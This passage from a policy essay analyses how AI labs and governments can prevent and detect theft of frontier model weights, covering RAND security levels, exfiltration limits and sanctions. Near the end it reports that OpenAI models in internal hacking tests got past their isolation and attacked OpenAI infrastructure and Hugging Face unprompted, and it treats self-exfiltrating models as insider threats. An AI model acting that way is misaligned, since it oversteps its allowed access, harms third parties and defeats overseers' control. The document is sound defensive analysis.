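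If these reports are right, nine months of public accusations achieved less than the safeguards did. Uren had doubted that the US government could do much about a market where resellers offer Claude for 70% to 90% below the official price and sell their customers' conversations to model makers. The American companies seem to have had more success than Uren expected the government to have. Moonshot's move to other models still fits the prediction that the market would adapt.

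### How stealing weights would differ

Stealing weights might provoke a harsher response than distillation did. Breaking into a company's servers is a crime in the United States, which charged five Chinese officers with hacking in 2014, and a government couldn't defend it as a standard training method. American businesses would also have less reason to oppose penalties. They objected to penalties on Moonshot because they use its models, but they get nothing from a model used only inside a foreign ministry.

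Stealing weights would also be much harder to detect than distillation. A distiller has to send millions of requests to the victim's computers, and most of the accused companies then publish or sell the resulting model. A thief who has copied the weights never needs to contact the developer again. Detection would also be less useful to the victim, because Anthropic could close the distillers' accounts and change how Claude answers them, but it couldn't do anything to a stolen copy running on someone else's chips.

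The accused distillers were also companies, which should be easier to deter than an intelligence service. The American agencies claimed only that Beijing probably knew what the companies were doing. If naming the companies and threatening sanctions did not stop them, an intelligence service has little reason to take the same threats more seriously, unless it believes Washington would respond differently to the theft of model weights.

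## How far security can prevent theft, and what it costs

If threats do little to deter an intelligence service, the laboratory has to keep it out. In the earlier example, that meant cutting the chance of a successful break-in to about one in ten. The leading American laboratories are probably far from that against the best state hackers, and getting there would slow their research.

### RAND's five levels

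RAND's 2024 report on model weights is still the usual standard for assessing their security, and in July 2026 RAND adapted its framework to research know-how. The 2024 report lists 38 ways to steal weights. Many are mundane, such as guessing a password or bribing an employee, but the list also includes armed break-ins and a military takeover of the site. One method uses a $180 USB cable that gives a remote attacker control of any computer it is plugged into. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods somewhere.

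RAND also sorted attackers into five classes by their resources. Each security level includes all the measures from the levels below it and should stop the attacker class with the same number.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, logins that need more than a password |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
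| SL3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees | Central storage, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight layers |

RAND estimated that the top cyber powers can run the operations in the fourth row more than 100 times a year. A laboratory at SL3 is therefore exposed to routine state operations as well as to the rare billion-dollar effort. Eight of the 38 attack methods are probably beyond gangs and insiders but feasible for states, so a company that has planned only for criminals may have no defence against those eight.

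At SL5, nobody could enter the room where the weights are stored without supervision, and guards would routinely inspect devices. Key hardware would come with a mathematical proof that it works as designed. The company would also have to provide personal security for its executives. RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible", that some of the work might take years, and that laboratories would probably need help from national security agencies. Even then, RAND claims only that an SL5 system could "plausibly" stop most top-priority operations, and it is unclear whether "most" means nine out of ten.

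The experts RAND consulted disagreed most about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best-resourced states.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, is trying to make the top level, SL5, achievable by 2028 or 2029. Its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on what a laboratory must start years ahead, such as buildings and chips, so that it could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The weights would be kept in "enclaves", each inside a single building, on a network with no outside connection. Only software that the laboratory had tested and cryptographically signed could run there.

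Such a network suits a model that only the laboratory's own staff use. A model on sale to the public has to be reachable over the internet, and RAND said that protecting one to SL5 would need more research. The best reason to steal weights is to get a model that isn't on sale yet, so this limitation is less serious than it sounds.

### Where the laboratories stand

Two people told the Financial Times that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays the newspaper's December 4 report. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully" at SL3.

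Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, which is a fair reason to doubt the exact score. But Anthropic itself had reported in August that its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or states using chains of previously unknown software flaws, and that no leading developer met that standard. If so, Google, Meta and xAI are no better protected against states, although the newspaper's sources spoke only about the other two developers.

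In July, a security startup called Hacktron broke into OpenAI by taking over two employees' accounts, according to *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026). Copying the company's weights should be harder, because they should have further protection, but a state has far more resources than a startup.

The companies have been more specific about what the law should require than about when they will reach SL4. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that leading developers secure their whole development environment against outsiders and insiders, publish an outline of their security, give a government agency the details on request and test their defences regularly. Senior security staff from both companies contributed to the draft SL5 standard, though according to the draft, contributors do not necessarily endorse it.

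Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the laboratories' spending on security did not match their warnings about AI. She thought they could do much more and that governments should require them to.

### Keeping the file inside

The cheapest protection is to keep fewer copies of the weights and give fewer people access to them. A thief can take a forgotten copy from a badly guarded server, however well the other copies are protected. Most researchers need only a model's answers, so a laboratory can give them software that sends questions to the model and returns its answers without exposing the file. Some of RAND's experts insisted on cutting the number of people with access to a few dozen at most, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

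Limits on outgoing data exploit the difference in size between a model and its answers. Suppose 2,000 researchers use an unreleased model and each receives five megabytes of text a day, which is more than 800,000 words. The building then needs to send out only 10 gigabytes a day. If the hardware allows no more than that, copying a two-terabyte file takes at least 200 days. With a 1% chance each day that somebody notices, the thief would finish undetected with probability

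0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13.

The same limit would not work for a popular chatbot. If 100 million customers each receive 5,000 words a day, the service sends out about three terabytes a day, which is more than the model's entire weights file. RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some considered them very useful and nearly painless, while others thought they were ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

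Compression also weakens any defence that relies on the file being large, as Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. They considered three remedies: making the weights harder to compress, a "moving target" defence that keeps changing what the thief is trying to copy, and hidden marks in the weights that would identify a stolen copy. They preferred the marks, which were cheap and fairly hard to remove. The marks help a lineage tester if the stolen model surfaces, but they don't prevent the theft.

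Encryption protects a stored file, but a chip normally has to decrypt the weights to use them, and an intruder who controls the computer can copy them while they are decrypted. Confidential computing prevents this by decrypting the weights only inside a part of the chip that even the computer's administrator can't read. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, though it wasn't ready for full-scale use in 2024.

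This protection still has gaps. Thiergart and colleagues point out that on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, some of it depends on the computer's main processor, so an attacker who subverts that processor might get around it. Chipmakers also design these features assuming that nobody will attack the chip physically. An intruder might also combine several approved operations to extract data that none of them would release alone. Fixing the hardware will take years, because laboratories have to ask for new features long before a chip goes into production.

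A more ambitious idea is a sealed device that runs a model without revealing its weights. Banks and internet companies already keep their most valuable encryption keys in hardware security modules, which can sign a document with a key but will not release it. RAND recommended developing something similar for AI models. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts from industry, government and civil society ranked a tamper-proof module for weights eighth in importance among possible projects, and confidential computing fourth. The AI version would be much harder to build, since a key is only a few hundred or thousand characters long, while a leading model needs many chips working together.

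### When the holder is allowed to have the model

Most of these measures do nothing about covert fine-tuning by a lawful holder. Limits on copies, staff and outgoing data protect the developer's premises, but the holder already has the model on its own premises. None of the measures can recall a model that the developer has published. A defence institute that downloads Llama gets a readable file and can train it however it likes.

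A developer that lets a customer run a closed model on the customer's own premises could use hardware to keep the customer from fine-tuning it. The developer could encrypt the weights so that they work only in chips that refuse unapproved software, and then approve software for answering questions but not for training. This is an inference from the signed-code rule in the SL5 draft, which Thiergart and colleagues wrote to prevent theft.

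The customer would also have the chips in its own building and could take as long as it wanted to dismantle them. Today's chips are not designed to resist attacks by a state laboratory. Even perfect hardware would not stop the customer from using the unmodified model for a forbidden purpose or training another model on its answers.

A developer that keeps the weights and offers fine-tuning through its API has more control, because it can inspect the training data and refuse the job. Whether it recognises a military purpose depends on how well the customer disguises the data.

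### A vault with millions of parts

Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, argues for optimism in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. He concedes that most research secrets will leak but thinks weights are easier to protect, because the file is huge and hardly anyone needs to handle it. He imagines a data centre where equipment at both ends of every cable lets through only approved kinds of data, and no one gets near the chips without several people watching.

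He points out that the private keys behind secure websites would be worth billions to a thief, yet companies routinely keep them safe while billions of people rely on them. Security can be imperfect as long as it makes stealing a model cost much more than building one.

But a website's most sensitive keys can sit in a safe for most of the year, whereas a useful model has to run all day on thousands of chips. Brundage's other comparison, with nuclear weapons, has the same weakness, because governments don't connect those weapons to customers, even though they keep them ready for use.

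In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, who led RAND's study, explains why a system secure enough to prevent theft would be hard to build. A computer system has millions of components, and Nevo estimates that its owner has never heard of about 98% of them. Many of these components could each defeat the rest of the security if they had a flaw. AI systems are less secure than most, because usually nobody has audited the software built into their chips, and some widely used AI programs come with warnings against using them where security matters.

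States can also collect unknown flaws in ways that criminals can't. Chinese rules require any researcher or company with a presence in China to report newly discovered flaws to the government, which, according to Nevo, passes them to its hackers. In the SolarWinds operation, Russian hackers put a backdoor into software updates that 18,000 organisations installed, then chose more than 200 to exploit. They had access for about 14 months before anyone caught them. Their victims included Microsoft and the Pentagon, neither of which had neglected security.

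Brundage and Nevo disagree less than this suggests, since Brundage relies on RAND's report for the technical details and Nevo helped write it. Optimists and pessimists disagree about how much isolation can achieve. If only a few kinds of data can enter or leave the vault, most flaws inside it become harder to exploit, because an intruder has fewer ways to reach them or get the weights out. But the vault still needs chips, software and guards, and a state can compromise any of them. The draft SL5 standard leaves open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without the government.

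Putting a number on how well SL5 could prevent theft would be overconfident, because nobody has built an SL5 system for a leading model and tested it against a state.

### What the laboratories give up

The main drawback of strict security is slower work. A researcher who can't see the weights may be unable to fix a problem, and a team that can't discuss its methods gets less help from colleagues. Brundage thought a measure would be out of the question if it slowed a company's research by half or drove its researchers to a competitor. Requiring government clearances would exclude many of the foreign researchers American laboratories depend on. The SL5 draft acknowledges that its requirement to move large files between buildings on encrypted disks might make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

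Part of the benefit of security goes to people outside the company, which gives the company less reason to pay for it. If a state steals a model and nobody finds out, the public is put at risk, but the company may lose nothing. Brundage therefore wants governments to help fund confidential computing and shared designs for secure APIs. A legal requirement would also keep American companies that invest in security from falling behind American competitors that otherwise wouldn't, though it wouldn't bind Chinese companies.

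In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) revealed that Anthropic had recently postponed pretraining its next model from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The delay of at least six weeks was mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. No incident had prompted it. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

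The best open model recently matched a closed one after 64 days, so a six-week delay is about two thirds of that lead. But starting six weeks late may not delay the release by six weeks, and nobody outside Anthropic can say how much of the delay was for security and how much for alignment.

Secure weights could also make a race between states more intense. If a rival can steal the winner's model, winning brings only a short lead and losing does little lasting harm. Suppose each month of sole possession benefits the leader by 10 units and harms the rival by 10 units. The difference between winning and losing is 20 units if the rival steals the model after one month, but 240 if the weights stay safe for a year, which gives both sides a much stronger reason to hurry. The rival may also have a stronger reason to sabotage the leader, since it can no longer count on catching up by theft.

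Harjas argues that weak security is the greater danger, because a laboratory can slow down to make its models safer only if it has a lead, and a theft would erase that lead. On this view, American laboratories shouldn't push ahead until they can keep states out. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, doubts that the lead would be long enough even without a theft. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, which would probably require an agreement with China.

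Better security could both give the leader room to slow down and give everyone more reason to want to be the leader. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the leader believes its rivals are close behind, and security does not help settle that.

### Hackers and defenders with AI

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* warns that AI can help malicious actors steal credentials, exploit software flaws and attack faster. Stealing credentials and exploiting flaws are old methods, so good ordinary security may still stop many of these attacks.

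That may reassure a laboratory worried about criminals, but not one worried about the best state attackers, who choose their targets carefully and use flaws nobody else knows about.

AI may also make RAND's classes less distinct. If a gang with good AI agents can do what once required a state's hackers, SL3 will no longer stop gangs. And a state that could run 100 standard operations a year might be able to run several times as many, which would raise the chance that at least one succeeds even if each was no better than before.

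Defenders can use the same tools. OpenAI describes the present as a "defender's window", when AI gives defenders an advantage that may not last. In August more than 100 signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, issued a similar warning in an open letter, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window" to defend against AI*. The mechanism is plausible, though companies that sell AI to defenders have an interest in promoting it. An AI agent could examine the millions of components that Nevo worries about, which no human team has time to do. Once the owner repaired a flaw that the agent found, any state that already knew of it could no longer use it. The agent would do much less to prevent theft by a bribed employee.

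The laboratories' own models are a new security risk. OpenAI reports that during internal tests of hacking ability, with some safeguards switched off, its models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing site that nobody had told them to attack. No state was involved, but if a laboratory's isolation failed against its own model, it might also fail against a state's hackers using a comparable one. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to copy itself outside the laboratory as a kind of disloyal insider, and expect much the same defences to work against both.

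Encryption may need replacing too. Faisal reports that the National Security Agency warned on December 2 that unpublished discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to some current systems, and that foreign states were already collecting encrypted data to read later. If a state had recorded a laboratory's weights as they were sent between data centres, it might be able to decrypt them years afterwards. The laboratory would have no log of a break-in, though the model would probably be obsolete by then.

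## How to divide effort between prevention and detection

Laboratories and governments need both security and detection, because neither is reliable enough alone. How they should divide their effort between the two depends on what the holder does with the model.

| What the holder does | What prevention can do | What detection can do | When detection comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases a stolen model or serves it through an API | Secure the weights beforehand | Identify the parent with a lineage test or planted markers | Days if someone is suspicious, perhaps years if the thief disguised the model |
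| Exports a stolen model to a third state | Secure the weights; limit the buyer's chips | Find informants in either country; test the model if the buyer lets outsiders use it | Probably months or years, or never |
| Uses a stolen model internally | Secure the weights | Find traces of the break-in or informants; test the model if a spy or inspector can reach it | Weeks if the victim notices the break-in, otherwise years or never |
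| Secretly fine-tunes weights it holds lawfully | Almost nothing if the weights are public | Find papers, procurement notices or captured equipment that reveal the purpose | Often a year or more after the work |

Lineage tests are most useful in the first case. If a state serves a stolen model through an API, quick detection can also limit the damage, because other governments can press the state or its hosting company to shut the service down. Nobody can withdraw weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

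An export lets a second group of people in on the secret. Suppose each state has an 8% chance a year of a leak through its own people, the earlier invented figure for a careful state. The chance that at least one of them leaks is then

1 − 0.92² ≈ 0.15.

The buyer also gains something to hold over the seller.

Controls on chips can still hinder the buyer after the theft. In November, BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, announced the new rule on foreign data centres. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it covers computing for companies from any country under an American arms embargo, not only China. It also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except to American-owned buyers. But a small intelligence service wouldn't need many chips.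 An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 would just hold a two-terabyte model and perhaps 50 could run it comfortably. The rule's threshold of about 750 H100s is enough to run about 15 copies.

To deter states from stealing weights for internal use, most of the effort has to go into securing the weights. The only real way to prevent covert fine-tuning of a public model is not to publish it, which would also deprive legitimate users of it. Governments worried about covert fine-tuning will therefore have to rely mainly on detection, even if it comes late.

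### Security and tracing together

In the earlier example, a thief who kept the weights secret expected to gain *p*(*V* − *qL*) − *c*, with *V* = 10, *L* = 8 and *c* = 1. The table shows what happens when better security halves *p*, the chance of a successful break-in, and when better tracing raises *q*, the chance of punishment despite secrecy.

| | *q* = 0.05 | *q* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.3 | 1.88 | 1.04 |
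| *p* = 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.02 |

Neither improvement alone deters this thief, but the two together almost do. With *q* at 0.4, security has to cut *p* only to just under 0.15, instead of 0.10, to make the theft no longer worthwhile.

Better security also reduces the benefit of tracing, because a thief who never gets the weights can't be punished for using them. Raising *q* to 0.4 lowers the payoff by 0.84 when *p* is 0.3, but by only 0.42 when *p* is 0.15. Cutting *p* by one percentage point lowers the payoff as much as raising *q* by four points at the starting values, and as much as raising it by eight once *p* has halved. That favours security unless tracing is much cheaper to improve, and nobody has measured what a percentage point of either costs.

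A better lineage test would hardly raise *q* at all. In the chain from theft to punishment, a flawless test raised the chance of punishing secret use only from 0.04 to 0.05, which would lower this thief's payoff by about 0.02. Reaching 0.4 would take many more informants, better intrusion records or inspectors. If attribution and punishment each had a 0.8 chance of following exposure, the chance of exposure would have to be

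0.4 / (0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 0.63.

At the 15% yearly risk suggested earlier for a careful state, that would take about six years. Most officials planning a theft would probably care less about a penalty six years away than about one next year.

Lineage tests do matter if the thief lets the model surface. Suppose public uses are worth an extra 3, as before, and the chance of punishment after surfacing is 0.41. With *p* at 0.15, surfacing would be worth 0.46, so a thief facing better tracing of secret use would launch a product instead. The chance of punishment after surfacing has to reach about 0.79 before surfacing stops being worthwhile, which requires good tests and governments that act on them.

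### Penalties and who would feel them

Large penalties have little deterrent effect without tracing. Tripling *L* to 24 would lower the payoff only from 1.88 to 1.64 when *q* is 0.05, but would turn a gain of 1.04 into a loss of 0.88 when *q* is 0.4.

The most detailed proposal for penalties is Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, from June 2026. It was written about distillation, so applying it to stolen weights is an inference. It recommends increasing the pressure in three phases:

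1. The Commerce Department puts DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List and normally refuses licences to supply them.
2. The president issues a new sanctions order. It stops American cloud companies from renting the laboratories computing for training, and freezes the assets of executives, engineers and account resellers who took part. Two complementary designations restrict American investment in the laboratories and Pentagon purchases from them.
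3. If the laboratories still don't change their behaviour, the government freezes their own assets and threatens foreign cloud companies that help them.

The first phase requires only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that a company is acting against American security or foreign policy interests. A lineage match and intrusion records could probably meet that standard. But listed Chinese companies have set up new, unlisted subsidiaries within weeks. Washington had a rule meant to close that gap but had suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce. The third phase would deal with subsidiaries better, because asset freezes automatically extend to any company in which the target owns at least half.

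The law might be clearer for stolen weights than for distillation. According to Just Security, it is unsettled whether a model's answers count as trade secrets, whereas a closely guarded weights file looks much more like one. But Just Security describes the existing cyber sanctions as covering theft for commercial advantage, which may not include theft by a spy agency that uses the model only for its own work. A new order could cover theft for any purpose.

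Even so, most of these penalties would hurt companies more than intelligence services, which have no American shareholders and don't sell to the Pentagon. Sanctions on individuals and intermediaries could reach the brokers in an export deal, but they would do little about a model used only inside the ministry that stole it.

Just Security recommends that each step come with clear conditions for lifting it, such as verifiable promises to stop distilling and close the fraudulent accounts. A company with stolen weights could visibly withdraw its product but couldn't prove that it had deleted the weights. The United States would have to decide whether withdrawal was enough, and the company would have little reason to withdraw the product if it wasn't.

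The other difficulty is political will, as Washington showed when it approved a listing of DeepSeek but did not publish it. Just Security warns that the United States has little capacity to separate heavy rare earths itself if China restricts them again.

### Announcing the penalty first

A government can try to make its threat more believable by committing in advance. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), a bill introduced in April, would do this in part. Officials would have 180 days to identify foreign entities behind "model extraction attacks", and the State Department would publish the attackers' names for up to five years. If an entity attacked after the first assessment, a committee would also have to vote on whether to add it to the Entity List. Earlier attacks would not trigger this mandatory vote, which gives companies a reason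 to stop.

The bill doesn't guarantee a penalty. The committee could vote against a listing, and the president "may" impose sanctions but doesn't have to. DeepSeek's case shows that even a vote in favour may not result in a penalty.

It also fits stolen weights badly. The opening mentions weights among the things attackers might acquire, but the definition of an attack refers to "querying" a model to build or improve another one. A hacker who copies the weights and runs them unchanged does neither. The public list appears to cover attacks from the past year, so a theft discovered two years later might be too old to include.

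A committee voted 43 to 0 to send the bill to the full House, according to The Lobby's legislation-tracking page, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). Hansen was still calling for the bill's passage in mid-November in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026).

Fedasiuk argues for punishing large-scale fraud rather than distillation itself, which every AI laboratory uses. A similar rule for weights could punish anyone who breaks in to copy them, whatever they do with the copy. Announcing such a rule would do most to deter companies and small states that depend on American trade.

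The main risk is that Washington would announce a penalty and then not impose it, which would make its next threat less believable. If a spy told it about a theft, it might have to choose between exposing the spy and letting the theft go unpunished. A moderate penalty may therefore deter better than a severe one, because a government is more likely to impose it. For example, a penalty of 8 imposed four times in five averages 6.4 per theft, while a penalty of 24 imposed one time in ten averages 2.4.

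### Letting inspectors in

An agreement between states could give inspectors access to models and data centres, which would let them run lineage tests on models used only internally. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how governments such as those of the United States and China might check each other's compliance with an AI treaty. It mostly covers limits on dangerous training, so it is an inference that its methods could also help find stolen weights.

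One method is a tamper-resistant record of every change to a model. Scher and Thiergart suggest that such a record could show whether one model is a slightly altered version of another. They also describe registries of how a data centre's chips have been used. A state with a leading model but no record of training it would have to explain where the model came from, even if inspectors did not know which laboratory to suspect.

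Inspectors could also run a lineage test on site. The victim would have to supply its own weights for the comparison, and neither side would want the other to see its weights. Scher and Thiergart describe protected areas inside chips that run only code both sides have approved. Such an area could in principle compare the two models and release only the score. In 2024, though, Nvidia's version worked on only one chip at a time, and nobody had tested such chips enough to trust them against a state. An intelligence agency would at least not have to reveal what it had asked the model, since the comparison needs only the weights or some harmless prompts.

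Insiders may be more useful than any of this equipment, since even a careful state needs staff who know about the model. Scher and Thiergart propose offering whistleblowers asylum and interviewing AI staff on neutral ground, and think both could be ready within a year.

A state that stole a model would presumably keep it away from any site it had declared to inspectors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests searching for undeclared sites with satellite and infrared images, suppliers' records, and checks for unexpected rooms, borrowed from nuclear inspections, in which inspectors compare a building with its design. It acknowledges that these methods might not find well-hidden sites. Scher and Thiergart would rather track the chips, and discuss whether to monitor only data centres with at least 1,000 H100s' worth of computing power. A thief with 50 chips would be far below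 that threshold. They also say intelligence agencies may find AI development and cyber operations hard to detect, and those are among the best reasons to steal a model.

States might not agree to inspections. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that Soviet objections to inspectors held up arms control during the Cold War, and that early agreements relied on satellites and other intelligence instead. The International Atomic Energy Agency took thirteen years to get a template for inspection agreements. The paper recommends protecting trade secrets and inspecting only the largest AI clusters. These limits might make a treaty easier to sign, but inspectors would miss a small secret installation.

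### Why inspection needs secure weights

To check how a state uses a model, inspectors have to know about every running copy. If someone steals a copy and runs it elsewhere, the records from the declared data centres may be accurate but no longer cover all the model's uses. Scher and Thiergart therefore think the most promising approach is to keep the weights in a few closely watched places. Security there must also guard against the developer, who might smuggle out a copy, and the other side must be able to verify it.

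Some equipment could serve both purposes. Scher and Thiergart propose limiting the connection between groups of chips to about 125 kilobytes a second, which is enough for text but far too slow for training a large model across the groups. At that speed, a two-terabyte file would take about 185 days to leave one group. But a thief who controlled 100 groups could take a different part from each and finish in under two days. The groups would also need occasional fast connections to load new models, and a thief could wait for one of these to copy the file.

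Inspectors might also steal what they came to check. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors with access to sensitive code could live on site for a time, with limits on contact with home. They also mention that a state could steal a rival's model to evaluate it. A government caught with stolen weights could claim it had only been checking for violations.

### How far to rely on detection

Detection is cheap compared with the isolated buildings and redesigned chips that the highest level of security requires, and it can work even after security has failed. A clear result also gives allies a reason to refuse to buy or host the model, even if they know nothing about the break-in. In the earlier example with *p* at 0.3, a thief who faced a 90% chance of punishment after surfacing still expected to gain 0.74. If allies joined in and doubled the penalty to 16, the thief would expect to lose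 1.42.

But allies would want to see the evidence. Fedasiuk quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying in July that the government was "finding watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. No public test results appear to have followed.

The argument for relying less on detection is that it comes late, misses most internal use and does not oblige governments to act. The distillation dispute supports this argument. Just Security argued that the companies' technical defences would not deter Chinese laboratories, but those defences seem to have slowed the laboratories more than the US government's accusations did. Prevention also had limits. The Business Times reports that Z.ai, whose flagship model was late, released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model and says performs as well as models three or four times its size.

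For a laboratory, this suggests spending most of its money on security and a little on detection measures that must be in place before a theft, such as planting different markers in each internal version and keeping dated records of its weights. Governments have more influence over *q* and *L*. To deter secret use, they would probably get more from recruiting informants and agreeing on penalties with allies than from paying for a more accurate lineage test.
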